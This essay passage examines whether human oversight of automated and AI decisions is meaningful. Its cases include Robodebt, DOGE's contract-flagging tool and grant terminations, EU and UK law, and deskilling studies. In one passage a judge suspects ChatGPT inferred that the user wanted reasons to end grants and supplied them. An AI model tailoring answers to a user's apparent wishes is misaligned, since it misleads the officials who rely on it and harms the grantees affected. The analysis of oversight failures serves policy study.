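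*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published about its own staff, reports that by August 2026 AI agents directed by employees worked six times as many hours as the employees themselves. The agents' hours had first exceeded the employees' in March. In the research groups the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* in the Financial Express.

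Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the figures by department, based on a reading speed of 250 words a minute.

| Department | Hours needed to read one week's agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
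| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

A week has 168 hours, so an engineer reading nonstop could get through about 40% of the text. The figure for engineers probably exaggerates the problem, because nobody needs to read every intermediate step of a program that passes its tests. The estimate for lawyers may be too low, because 250 words a minute is a comfortable speed for reading a novel, but finding a bad clause in a contract requires slower reading.

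According to the study in Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, an agent was waiting for a person during 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions. People were therefore still giving instructions and approvals, but more requests were queued behind each one. Hochstein points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business, and a bank could let them wait. He also quotes an engineer who compares the agents to children, for whom an unopened juice box is as much of an emergency as a bleeding finger. If every request looks urgent, a request to approve a new criterion can look no more important than a request to approve a file name.

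Employees have responded by building tools to manage the agents. The share of interactive sessions spent on this "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%. Hochstein's examples include an agent that triages other agents' requests and one that reviews another agent's output. These tools may be the only practical way to cope, but an employee who relies on the triage agent has also handed over the choice of which matters deserve a person's attention.

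Anthropic is an extreme case because its staff know the technology well and it has a commercial interest in showing that the technology gets a lot done. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports the study's caution that other companies can't copy many of Anthropic's practices. The study measures how much there was to read, but it doesn't show how much people read or whether their decisions got worse.

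Another Anthropic study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), is more reassuring. It analysed about 400,000 coding sessions and found that people typically made most decisions about what to do, while Claude made most decisions about how to do it. This leaves people in charge of the goal, but some decisions about how to do a task include choosing criteria, as the choice of a productivity measure did in the trial with the farming cooperative.

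### When checking stops being worthwhile

People with too much to read have to decide what to check, and a simple model shows what happens if they decide sensibly. Suppose that checking one of the software's decisions takes 5 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and that each uncaught error costs 200 minutes to put right later. If the software is wrong in a share *e* of cases, a check saves on average

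*e* × 0.8 × 200 = 160*e* minutes.

Checking is worthwhile when this is more than 5 minutes, which happens when the error rate is above 5 / 160, or about 3.1%. The table assumes that people check every case above that rate and none below it.

| Error rate | Minutes a check saves | Worth 5 minutes? | Uncaught errors per 1,000 cases | Total cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | Yes | 20 | 9,000 |
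| 5% | 8 | Yes | 10 | 7,000 |
| 4% | 6.4 | Yes | 8 | 6,600 |
| 3% | 4.8 | No | 30 | 6,000 |
| 1% | 1.6 | No | 10 | 2,000 |

At a 5% error rate, the software makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases, and the checks miss 10 of them. At 1% it makes 10 mistakes, but nobody checks, so all 10 get through. The software makes a fifth as many mistakes at 1% as at 5%, but an applicant is just as likely to suffer from an uncaught one, and at 3% the applicant is more likely to.

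The bank loses less time overall with every improvement in the software, from 7,000 minutes at a 5% error rate to 2,000 at 1%, so the people who stop checking are neither lazy nor irrational. Part of the problem is that they count only the bank's losses. If each uncaught error also costs the applicant the equivalent of 500 minutes, a check at a 1% error rate saves 5.6 minutes and becomes worthwhile again, but the bank has little reason to count the applicant's loss unless someone requires it to.

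Workload also affects whether a check is worthwhile. An officer with a long queue gives up other useful work to make each check. If a check takes 5 minutes that would have saved 10 minutes elsewhere, the officer should skip it even at a 5% error rate. As a result, 50 errors per 1,000 cases get through instead of 10.

Nobody tells the officer the software's true error rate, so the officer has to judge it from experience. An officer who checks 20 files a day will catch an error on most days if the software is wrong 5% of the time, but only about one every six working days if it is wrong 1% of the time. After a few months at the lower rate, checking feels like a waste of time. If the software later gets worse, an officer who has stopped checking may be slow to find out.

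### Why a flawed criterion is worse

In the model, errors are independent, and a careful reader has a good chance of catching each one. Neither assumption holds when the criterion is flawed. Suppose the software refuses applicants whose chance of default is above 15%. Nobody at the bank has examined that cut-off, and the loan committee would have chosen 20% if it had discussed it. If 60 of every 1,000 applicants fall between the two cut-offs, the software refuses all 60.

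An officer who checks those files will find correct figures and a correctly applied cut-off. The catch rate falls from 80% to zero, so 5,000 minutes of checking would leave all 60 refusals in place. They don't show up in the measured error rate either.

Ordinary mistakes also tend to affect different people, helping some applicants and hurting others, but a cut-off works against the same group every time. If other banks buy the same software and keep the same setting, the baker can't avoid the cut-off by applying to them.

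Repetition also makes the time spent examining a criterion small compared with the time lost to its errors. If six people spent two hours discussing the cut-off, the meeting would take 720 minutes of their combined time. The 60 unwanted refusals, at 200 minutes each, take 12,000 minutes. But the officer, who has a queue of files waiting, sees only one refusal at a time and may have no power to call the meeting. The committee has that power, but it sees a system that makes very few errors.

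## Human approval in organisations and in law

Organisations and lawmakers often respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring a person to approve each decision. If that person lacks the time, information or power to change it, the oversight is nominal.

Fixing one of these shortages may not help with the others. A loan officer with four hundred files a day needs more time, but it won't help if head office reverses every override. An officer with plenty of time and authority may still see "18%" on the screen but not the one-year window behind it.

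An institution can use a framework that none of its officials has examined, even if nobody is careless. Suppose a vendor ships lending software with a cut-off of 15% because the demonstration needed a number, and expects each bank to choose its own. The bank's purchasing team compares prices, its statisticians confirm that the score predicts default, and its lawyers read the contract. The committee approves the software because the statisticians were satisfied, and the officers trust it because the committee approved it. Nobody has considered whether 15% is the right figure.

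### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover supposed overpayments from people on welfare. It began as a pilot in early 2015 and ran under several official names until late 2019, according to *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, staff guidance from the benefits agency Services Australia. The scheme did not need AI, and the public inquiry described its automation as a system of business rules that could take only specific, predefined actions, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

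People on benefits had to report their income every fortnight. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, explains that the software divided a person's yearly income, taken from tax records, by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the two differed, it raised a debt.

Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, spends the other half on benefits with no income, and reports all of this truthfully. The year's income is 13 × $2,000 = $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit is $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned, the student was entitled to the full $600 in each of the 13 fortnights without work and owes nothing. But the software applies the $1,000 average to those fortnights, which would cut the benefit to $100, so it calculates an overpayment of 13 × $500 = $6,500.

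Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but the wrong one when earnings vary, as they often do for people who move on and off benefits.

Officials chose this rule. LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, traces it to a June 2014 Department of Human Services minute that did not identify the law as an obstacle. The Department of Social Services took its own legal advice and learned that November that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The inquiry found no evidence that the Department of Human Services heard about this advice at the time. The scheme went ahead even though someone had examined the criterion and found the flaw.

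In Robodebt's online phase, no one reviewed the debts. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the inquiry's finding that there was no "meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and notifying people of them. Clarke's case study of the scheme describes how recipients had to disprove the debts themselves, with documents about their income from years earlier. About 526,000 people received debt notices. The scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued it until November 2019, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the inquiry's report.

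No person decided individual cases in the online phase, so it was not deliberative displacement. But having an officer approve each debt might not have helped much. With the tax record and the reported income on the screen, the officer would have seen a correct yearly total, correctly divided, and a real discrepancy. The error would have shown up only in payslips for the fortnights in question. Checking those would have taken labour, and Clarke lists saving labour among the scheme's purposes.

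### The "munchable" contracts

In February 2025, an executive order gave US government agencies 30 days to review their contracts. At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former members of the armed forces, software engineer Sahil Lavingia built an AI tool to help with the review. He worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body created by President Trump. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom that obtained the code, reported that Lavingia had no experience in health care or government and wrote the first version of the tool on his second day. He put the number of contracts at 90,000, which would have meant reviewing 3,000 a day.

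The tool labelled more than 2,000 contracts "MUNCHABLE", meaning the VA could cancel them. Its main test was whether a contract directly supported patient care. Lavingia and his DOGE colleagues wrote the instructions, but they left much to the language model, according to ProPublica's analysis of the prompts.

| What the model had to judge | What the prompts left out |
|---|---|
| Whether the work was "core medical/benefits" | A definition |
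| Whether a consultant was necessary | What makes a consultant necessary |
| Whether a contract involved diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) | A definition |
| Whether the price was reasonable | What the government normally pays |
| Whether VA staff could do the work themselves | How the VA operates, including its hiring freeze |

The model also received only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words. It marked internet service for VA offices as "munchable" because the service was several steps removed from patient care. It also marked a contract to maintain the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients. It had failed to extract any of that contract's details and classified the services as administrative by default.

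ProPublica found that DOGE staff clarified the prompt to fix past errors only where the model had flagged too few contracts. Such corrections could only lengthen the list of flagged contracts. Lavingia thought one of these passages in the prompt probably followed a colleague's complaint that the tool was not aggressive enough.

Lavingia gave VA employees the list, with the munchable contracts at the top. He said no contract ended without human review and that he would never recommend simply following his code's output. The VA said contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times.

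Some of this review worked. The tool had valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000, and Lavingia said VA staff later corrected such errors. A price is easy to check against a public database, but it is less clear whether anyone questioned using "direct patient care" as a test, even though doctors and nurses need a good deal of indirect support to treat patients.

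It is also unclear how much power the reviewers had. Some employees told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decisions. In cuts earlier that year, before the tool existed, staff sometimes had only hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited their justification to 255 characters.

ProPublica confirmed that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen contracts on the list, including one to maintain a gene sequencer used in cancer research. It later reported that Democrats on the Senate's veterans committee had counted 655 cancelled contracts, but nobody has established how many the tool influenced. The case is therefore weaker evidence that oversight was nominal, though the prompts are good evidence that the framework was badly specified.

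### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

A court case produced much fuller evidence about another DOGE project. In April 2025, the US government terminated more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds scholarship, museums and archives. In a ruling on 7 May, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) described how DOGE had selected the grants.

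NEH staff had already rated grants for their connection to DEI and marked some "N/A". Justin Fox, who worked for DOGE, gave ChatGPT short spreadsheet descriptions of these grants and asked about each, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to answer in under 120 characters, beginning with yes or no and giving a reason.

Fox chose the question, and the words "at all" set a very low threshold. But he did not define DEI, so ChatGPT supplied the definition, and he testified that he didn't know how it understood the term. The prompt records this division of work, as Mühlhoff argues prompts do.

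ChatGPT's definition of DEI was broad enough to include most work in the humanities. It classified the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany as related to DEI on the grounds that the project would celebrate the city's historic architecture and culture. It also included a project to digitise old radio broadcasts of the Boston Pops orchestra, on the grounds that sharing cultural heritage promotes inclusion.

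Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chair, received lists with a yes or no and a "DEI Rationale" for each grant. Nobody told him that ChatGPT had written the rationales. He still noticed that some made no sense, and on 1 April he asked Fox to let those grants continue. Fox and his colleague Nate Cavanaugh rejected the request. DOGE staff then wrote the termination notices and typed McDonald's name at the bottom.

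McDonald testified that he was the final decision-maker, but the judge, Colleen McMahon, concluded that his name was a "fig leaf". This is a clear case of nominal oversight. McDonald had already found errors and objected to them, so he needed the power to keep a grant, and a warning about automation bias would not have helped him.

ChatGPT may not have changed many of the outcomes. The court found that the government terminated 1,057 grants solely because this process had linked them to DEI. But DOGE spared only about 40 of the grants awarded under the previous administration, so it might have ended many of the others even if ChatGPT had not linked them to DEI. The judge suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to end grants, and had supplied them. Under oath, Fox also agreed with some of ChatGPT's answers. The ruling shows that officials adopted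 ChatGPT's reasons without meaningful review, but not that they would have decided differently without them.

The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any questionable classifications. McMahon rejected this, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". She held that the terminations violated constitutional protections for free speech and equal treatment, and that DOGE had no authority to make them. The government appealed in July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's record of *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

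### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, whose experiments with Chen found that risk scores change how people weigh risk, had already criticised this kind of approval. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people can't do the oversight most of them require. Reviewers are supposed to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but the evidence suggests that people do this badly.

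Green's second claim follows from the first. If the reviewer can't fix the system's flaws, requiring human review makes the system look safer without making it safer. An agency can then defend a system it should not be using by pointing to the reviewer, and can blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

Officials use human involvement as a defence. Critics of automated assessments in Australia's disability insurance scheme called them "Roboplanning". According to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, the minister, Bill Shorten, rejected the comparison with Robodebt, saying that the assessments kept a human in the loop and allowed manual changes. Whether he was right depends on how often staff made changes and whether they had time to.

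Green proposes moving the burden to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and approve or reject it.

People can sometimes oversee an algorithm, as the child-welfare workers in Allegheny County did using information of their own and McDonald did using his expertise. Green's first claim is therefore too strong if it means that nobody can. But a rule that only requires a human reviewer doesn't give the reviewer the necessary information or expertise.

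Besides catching errors, people can listen to an applicant explain unusual circumstances, or tell them why they were refused. AIhub argues that removing people from Robodebt denied recipients any recourse or understanding of the decision. A reviewer who rarely makes a bank's decisions more accurate might still be worth having if the baker can talk to them, although the conversation would be of limited use if the reviewer couldn't change anything.

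Green's alternative could also become a formality, because a panel can approve an algorithm without examining it, just as an officer can approve a loan without examining it. Robodebt went through the Australian government's budget process as a formal proposal, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. Publishing the case for averaging incomes might have helped more than another internal approval, because anyone who had done irregular work could have explained the problem.

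### An experiment with bankers and recruiters

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested human oversight with about 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. They made lending and hiring decisions, some with advice from an AI designed to be fair and others with advice from a generic AI that discriminated.

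The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair AI, so their oversight did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination. Decisions made with the fair AI showed less gender bias, although the professionals' own biases still affected them. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that participants needed guidance on when to override the AI.

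The experiment supports Green's view, since the participants had relevant jobs rather than being members of the public. It also suggests that changing the AI had more effect than adding a person to watch it. But the decisions were simulated, and participants who ignored discrimination in the experiment might be more careful when a real applicant could complain.

Discrimination is also hard for an officer to detect from a small number of files. Suppose software approves 70% of men and 60% of women with the same finances, and an officer reviews ten applications from each group. By chance, the women would get at least as many approvals as the men in about 40% of such batches, so the officer could review every file carefully and see no pattern. If the bank compared 1,000 men with 1,000 women, it would expect to find about 700 approvals for the men and 600 for the women, a gap far too large to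 be explained by chance.

This is a practical argument for oversight of the whole system. The officer may be the right person to notice that the baker's takings are wrong, but someone with data on thousands of applicants has to look for unfair patterns.

### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Since 2018, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. If the exception is a contract or consent, people can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

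The word "solely" creates a loophole. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports criticism that a multi-stage process with minimal human involvement arguably falls outside the rule. European regulators have tried to close the loophole by saying that token involvement does not count and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

*Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) describes an April 2023 ruling by an appeal court in Amsterdam that several processes at the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola were automated decisions. These included calculating prices, scoring drivers for possible fraud and deactivating their accounts. Uber had people involved in some deactivations, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic.

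The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores for lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA about her score, and it declined to reveal how it weighted her information. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores, and that the lender made the decisions.

The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, both companies could avoid responsibility, because the score's producer would say it had made no decision and the lender might be unable to explain the score.

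The ruling is unusually relevant to displacement because its test is what determines the outcome, not just who signs. If a bank refuses nearly everyone with a poor score, having an officer click "refuse" does not take the score outside Article 22. But the ruling does not specify how strongly the decision must depend on the score, and a bank could try to avoid Article 22 by having officers depart from the score now and then.

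### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act instead regulates how companies design and use certain systems. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee "high-risk" AI, a category that includes systems that assess a person's creditworthiness. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

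These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date for uses such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027.

Naming automation bias is a good start, but awareness is a weak remedy, since training about it reduced only one kind of error in the flight simulator. The power to reverse an output is more useful, if the organisation lets people use it. The Act separately requires organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and McDonald's case shows why this is worth stating explicitly.

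Article 14 focuses on a system's output, so an officer could satisfy it without asking whether 15% is the right cut-off. Article 27 of the Act comes closer to Green's proposal. It requires public bodies, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring, to assess a system's effects on people's fundamental rights before they start using it. This could prompt a bank to discuss the cut-off, though the article doesn't specifically require it to.

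The Act would probably not apply to Robodebt at all. Its definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people, and dividing by 26 is such a rule.

### The UK's test of meaningful human involvement

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. A decision now counts as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone.

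The wording makes it harder to pass off a reflexive click as a human decision. But the Act also made it easier for organisations to use automated decisions. They can generally do so if they provide safeguards, unless the decisions involve especially sensitive data, such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for human intervention.

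A bank with a purely nominal reviewer may therefore decide to remove the reviewer and provide the safeguards. That might be an improvement, since the baker would at least know that software had made the decision and could ask for a person to review it. However, that person might apply the same cut-off.

### What these rules would catch

The table shows how each of the three rules would probably apply if the situation arose where that rule is in force. For Article 22 and the UK test, "caught" means that the law would treat the decision as automated, even if the law then allowed the decision.

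| Situation | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act Article 14 | UK test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt's online phase | Caught | Not covered, because fixed rules are not AI | Caught |
| The "munchable" list | Mostly not covered, because the contracts are with companies | Not a listed high-risk use | Mostly not covered |
| Humanities grants to individual scholars | Arguable, because Fox could have changed an answer | Not a listed high-risk use | Arguable |
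| A loan officer approves nearly every verdict unread | Caught | Covered, and probably breached | Caught |
| A loan officer studies every file but applies a cut-off nobody examined | Depends on how strongly the score determines the result | Covered, but possibly satisfied | Probably not caught |

If the baker applies through a company, the two data-protection rules may not help, because they protect individuals. Even for an individual, the last row is the hardest case. The human involvement looks meaningful because the officer is competent, takes time over each file and can override the software. There is therefore little legal ground to object, although one unexamined number may decide many of the cases.

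Ordinary public law worked better against Robodebt and the grant terminations. Australian social security law specified how to calculate income, and Congress had specified who awards NEH grants and what the grants should support. Those laws already fixed parts of the framework, so lawyers and judges could compare the officials' criteria with the legal ones. The process was still slow, as the Australian government abandoned averaging only five years after the first legal warning, and the grant recipients waited 13 months for a final judgment from the trial court.

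Public access to the rules can help people find such conflicts sooner. Biber describes a Swedish journalist who went to court to see the code that the town of Trelleborg used for welfare decisions. The town called the code a trade secret, but the court ruled that it was a public document.

A private bank has no comparable duty to publish its code, and no law specifies whether it should refuse loans at 15% or 20%. In a February 2025 case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, the Court of Justice ruled that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles behind an automated credit assessment. The baker might therefore learn which facts led to a refusal, and perhaps the cut-off, without the bank having to explain why it chose it.

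## Is it a mistake to let a better system set the framework?

Suppose a bank's software makes better lending decisions than its officers do. Asking an officer to think about the cut-off could then do applicants more harm than good. The argument for deferring to the software has three steps:

1. The system decides better than the person does, by the person's own standards.
2. The person can't reliably tell when the system is wrong.
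3. Overriding the system therefore makes decisions worse, by those same standards.

A conscientious officer who accepts the argument's first two steps seems to have a duty to stop interfering, so the argument doesn't assume that officers are lazy.

Some arithmetic shows how hard it is to improve on a good system. Suppose each file has two possible verdicts and the software is right in a share *q* of cases. The officer overrides a share *v* of its wrong verdicts and a share *u* of its right ones. Overriding helps only if it corrects more verdicts than it spoils:

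(1 − *q*) × *v* > *q* × *u*, or equivalently *v* / *u* > *q* / (1 − *q*).

If the software is right 95% of the time, the officer improves accuracy only by being more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong verdict as a right one. An officer who overrides 40% of the wrong verdicts and 4% of the right ones is good at spotting mistakes. But in 1,000 files, that officer corrects 20 of the 50 wrong verdicts and reverses 38 of the 950 right ones, so accuracy falls from 95% to 93.2%.

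### What happens when people have the last word

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, gathered 106 experiments that measured how well people did alone, AI did alone and the two did together. In more than 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as in the argument here. The same researchers later built an automated review that covers generative AI, such as chatbots, and *AutoAnalysis* (2026) reports its results up to October 2026.

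Both reviews measure effects in standard deviations, so an effect of 0.5 means the average result rose by half the typical spread between results.

| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 370 effects from 74 papers, mostly on older kinds of AI | 1,955 effects from 420 papers on generative AI |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with whichever did better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

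AI usually helps people, but on average they would do better to find out whether the person or the AI is better at the task and let the better one do it alone. In the 2024 review, the loss from combining them came from cases where the AI was better alone, in which adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI. Adding the AI raised performance by 0.46 when the person was better alone.

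*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a medical trial in which physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The physicians with access missed most of what the model could have contributed.

But people can sometimes tell when a system is wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same interface for several tasks. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When classifying pictures of birds, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI again 73% and the two together 90%. The AI misclassified 27 birds in every 100 and the combination only 10, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

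The second step of the argument therefore holds for only some tasks, even within one job. A loan officer may be worse than the software at predicting default but better at recognising that poor August sales are normal for a florist.

People can also contribute without overriding the AI. In the 2026 review, human-AI combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This finding is exploratory, because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The comparison with AI alone uses only 171 of the 1,955 effects. AI agents also did the review's searching and data extraction, with small checks by the researchers.

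### "Better" presupposes criteria

In every experiment in those reviews, researchers chose a score, such as the share of birds classified correctly. Without it, nobody could have judged whether the person or the AI was better. The first step of the argument also needs a standard, since "better by the person's own standards" assumes that the person has some. But a person who lets the system set the framework is handing those standards over.

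The baker's loan has an 18% chance of default, and whether the bank should make it depends on whose losses count. If only the bank's possible £6,000 gain and £24,000 loss count, the loan is worth 0.82 × £6,000 − 0.18 × £24,000 = £600 on average. If the £10,000 harm that a default would do to the baker counts too, it is worth −£1,200. Software with a 20% cut-off would approve the loan, which is right by the first standard, while software with a 15% cut-off would refuse it, which is right by the second. Even a perfectly accurate estimate of the chance of default wouldn't settle which standard to use.

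That standard can be something other than accuracy. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (Susienka, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose main aim is to avoid risky borrowers, even if that means turning away some safe ones. When that bank's software refuses a safe borrower, it may be working as the bank intended.

The argument from reliability therefore supports deferring to the software's estimate of default risk. It also supports deliberately delegating the verdict to the software, once the officer or the bank has chosen a standard and checked that the software meets it. It does not justify leaving the standard unexamined.

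One argument for deference is that software might learn an officer's standards from past decisions and apply them more consistently than the officer does when tired. A bank could test this by comparing the software's choices with the officer's, provided the officer decides before seeing the software's suggestion. Analysts in the Anthropic trial usually agreed with their agents, but a coin flip had determined what the agents favoured, so their agreement did not prove that the agents had learned the analysts' standards.

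Software might also be better at reasoning about the standards. Its output might show that nobody at the bank has counted the harm to the baker, which would be a good reason to consult it. But deferring on a prediction is reasonable because the officer can't inspect the future and has to rely on the software's record of past predictions. There is no such record for how much a baker's losses should count, and the officer can inspect the reasons.

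People already rely on doctors and lawyers without following all their reasoning, and it would be odd to forbid the same reliance on software. The comparison is a fair defence of relying on expert predictions, such as a surgeon's estimate that an operation has a one-in-ten chance of causing lasting pain. But expertise doesn't settle whether the operation is worth that chance to the patient, which is why a good surgeon asks. If the surgeon doesn't ask, the patient has much the same complaint as someone whose software set the cut-off without telling them.

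### Autonomy

Even if a system chose excellent criteria, people might lose something by not choosing their own. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) describe this as a loss of autonomy within a particular field, such as medicine or finance. They divide autonomy into competence, the ability to make informed judgments in the field, and authenticity, which requires that the values behind those judgments are the person's own.

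Buijsman and colleagues argue that competence suffers because AI systems rarely show signs of failing. Someone digging with a broken shovel notices at once. Radiologists know that a scan will be inaccurate if the patient doesn't hold their breath, and they can see when that happens. But a wrong risk score looks just like a right one, so the officer can't tell when to rely on it and when to stop and think. This inability to spot errors is the second step of the argument for deference, but Buijsman and colleagues treat it as a fault in the system's design. A bank could try making errors easier to see before concluding that people should defer because they can't see them.

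Buijsman and colleagues' argument about authenticity concerns slow changes in values. There is nothing wrong with people's values changing, as they do all the time, but a person can judge whether a change suits them only if they can notice it. They cite an experiment in which people classified medical images with help from a biased AI and kept making its kind of mistake after losing access to it. They also report that few people noticed the slant in Jakesch and colleagues' writing assistant (10% of those who already agreed with it and 30% of those who disagreed).

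It is hard to say how aware a person must be of a change in their values for the new values to count as authentic. If being able in principle to notice the change is enough, almost any change qualifies, including those in the writing experiment, since someone could have told the participants. Requiring the person to actually notice would rule out most ordinary values, because few people can say when they began to value thrift or good manners, or who taught them to. A better test may be how the person reacts on learning where a value came from. A lender who is annoyed to discover that a software default made them more cautious has a complaint that someone who learned thrift from a grandmother usually doesn't.

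Another objection comes from within the theory. Buijsman and colleagues accept that some losses of autonomy are harmless. A programmer who can no longer write code unaided may still be better off if they produce better software with AI, because giving up control of one task can give a person more control over their larger goals. The same might be true of an officer who gives up control of the cut-off.

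The answer depends on whether the officer still has a larger goal that the cut-off serves. The programmer still decides what the software is for and can see whether it works. An officer is in the same position if they want to help local shops survive and have good evidence that the bank's cut-off does so. But if the officer now defines a good loan as any loan below the cut-off, they have no larger goal by which to judge whether adopting the cut-off was a mistake.

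### Respect for the person affected

Autonomy concerns the officer, but the baker also has a stake in who decides. Susienka argues that leaving high-stakes decisions to AI can degrade human dignity even if the AI always reaches the same conclusion as a human expert. Her main cases involve people whose roles already give them obligations to each other, such as a judge and a defendant or a doctor and a patient.

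Her argument relies on what philosophers call recognition respect, the respect people are owed for being human moral agents. She argues that a person sentenced to life in prison deserves a decision from someone who understands what it means for that particular life and takes responsibility for it. She calls this bearing the moral weight. In her view, AI can't do this because it has no self-consciousness and doesn't share human vulnerability, and a person who merely reads out the AI's conclusion isn't doing it either.

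She argues that the decision-maker loses something too. A judge who has to apply a sentencing rule to the person standing in court may start to wonder whether the rule is right. She argues partly that such encounters keep people thinking about their laws and punishments, and that people who hand over the decisions may stop feeling responsible for the rules. This explains how displacement could leave a framework unexamined for years while every individual verdict remained correct.

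Accuracy matters to dignity as well. Suppose loan officers wrongly refuse 60 of every 1,000 good applicants and software wrongly refuses 40. Insisting on a human decision then denies 20 more of them a loan they should have had, and a considerate conversation may not console them. If the bank knows this and keeps the less accurate procedure, those applicants could fairly say that it hasn't taken them seriously.

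Susienka accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and that people who have suffered biased treatment might reasonably prefer it. She claims only that something is lost when AI decides, and that the public should choose which decisions need a human. She expects these to concern liberty, health and relationships, so the decision on a loan for a second bakery might not need one.

Human decisions don't always offer this respect either. An officer with four hundred files a day is unlikely to bear the moral weight of any of them. Susienka doubts that having a person approve the output would be enough, because that person would rarely override it and might be there mainly to take the blame. So her argument supports decisions by people who have time to consider the case and can answer for the result. The baker could still accept a computer's estimate of the default risk, as long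 as someone at the bank could explain why 18% was too high and was willing to hear why it might not be.

### Loss of skill

People who leave decisions to a system may become worse at making them. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI to spot growths in late 2021. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

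The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men, but the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out, however, that a before-and-after comparison can't separate lost skill from changes in effort, the mix of patients or general trends. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the doctors may mainly have missed less serious growths.

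A Norwegian trial found no such fall. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
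|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

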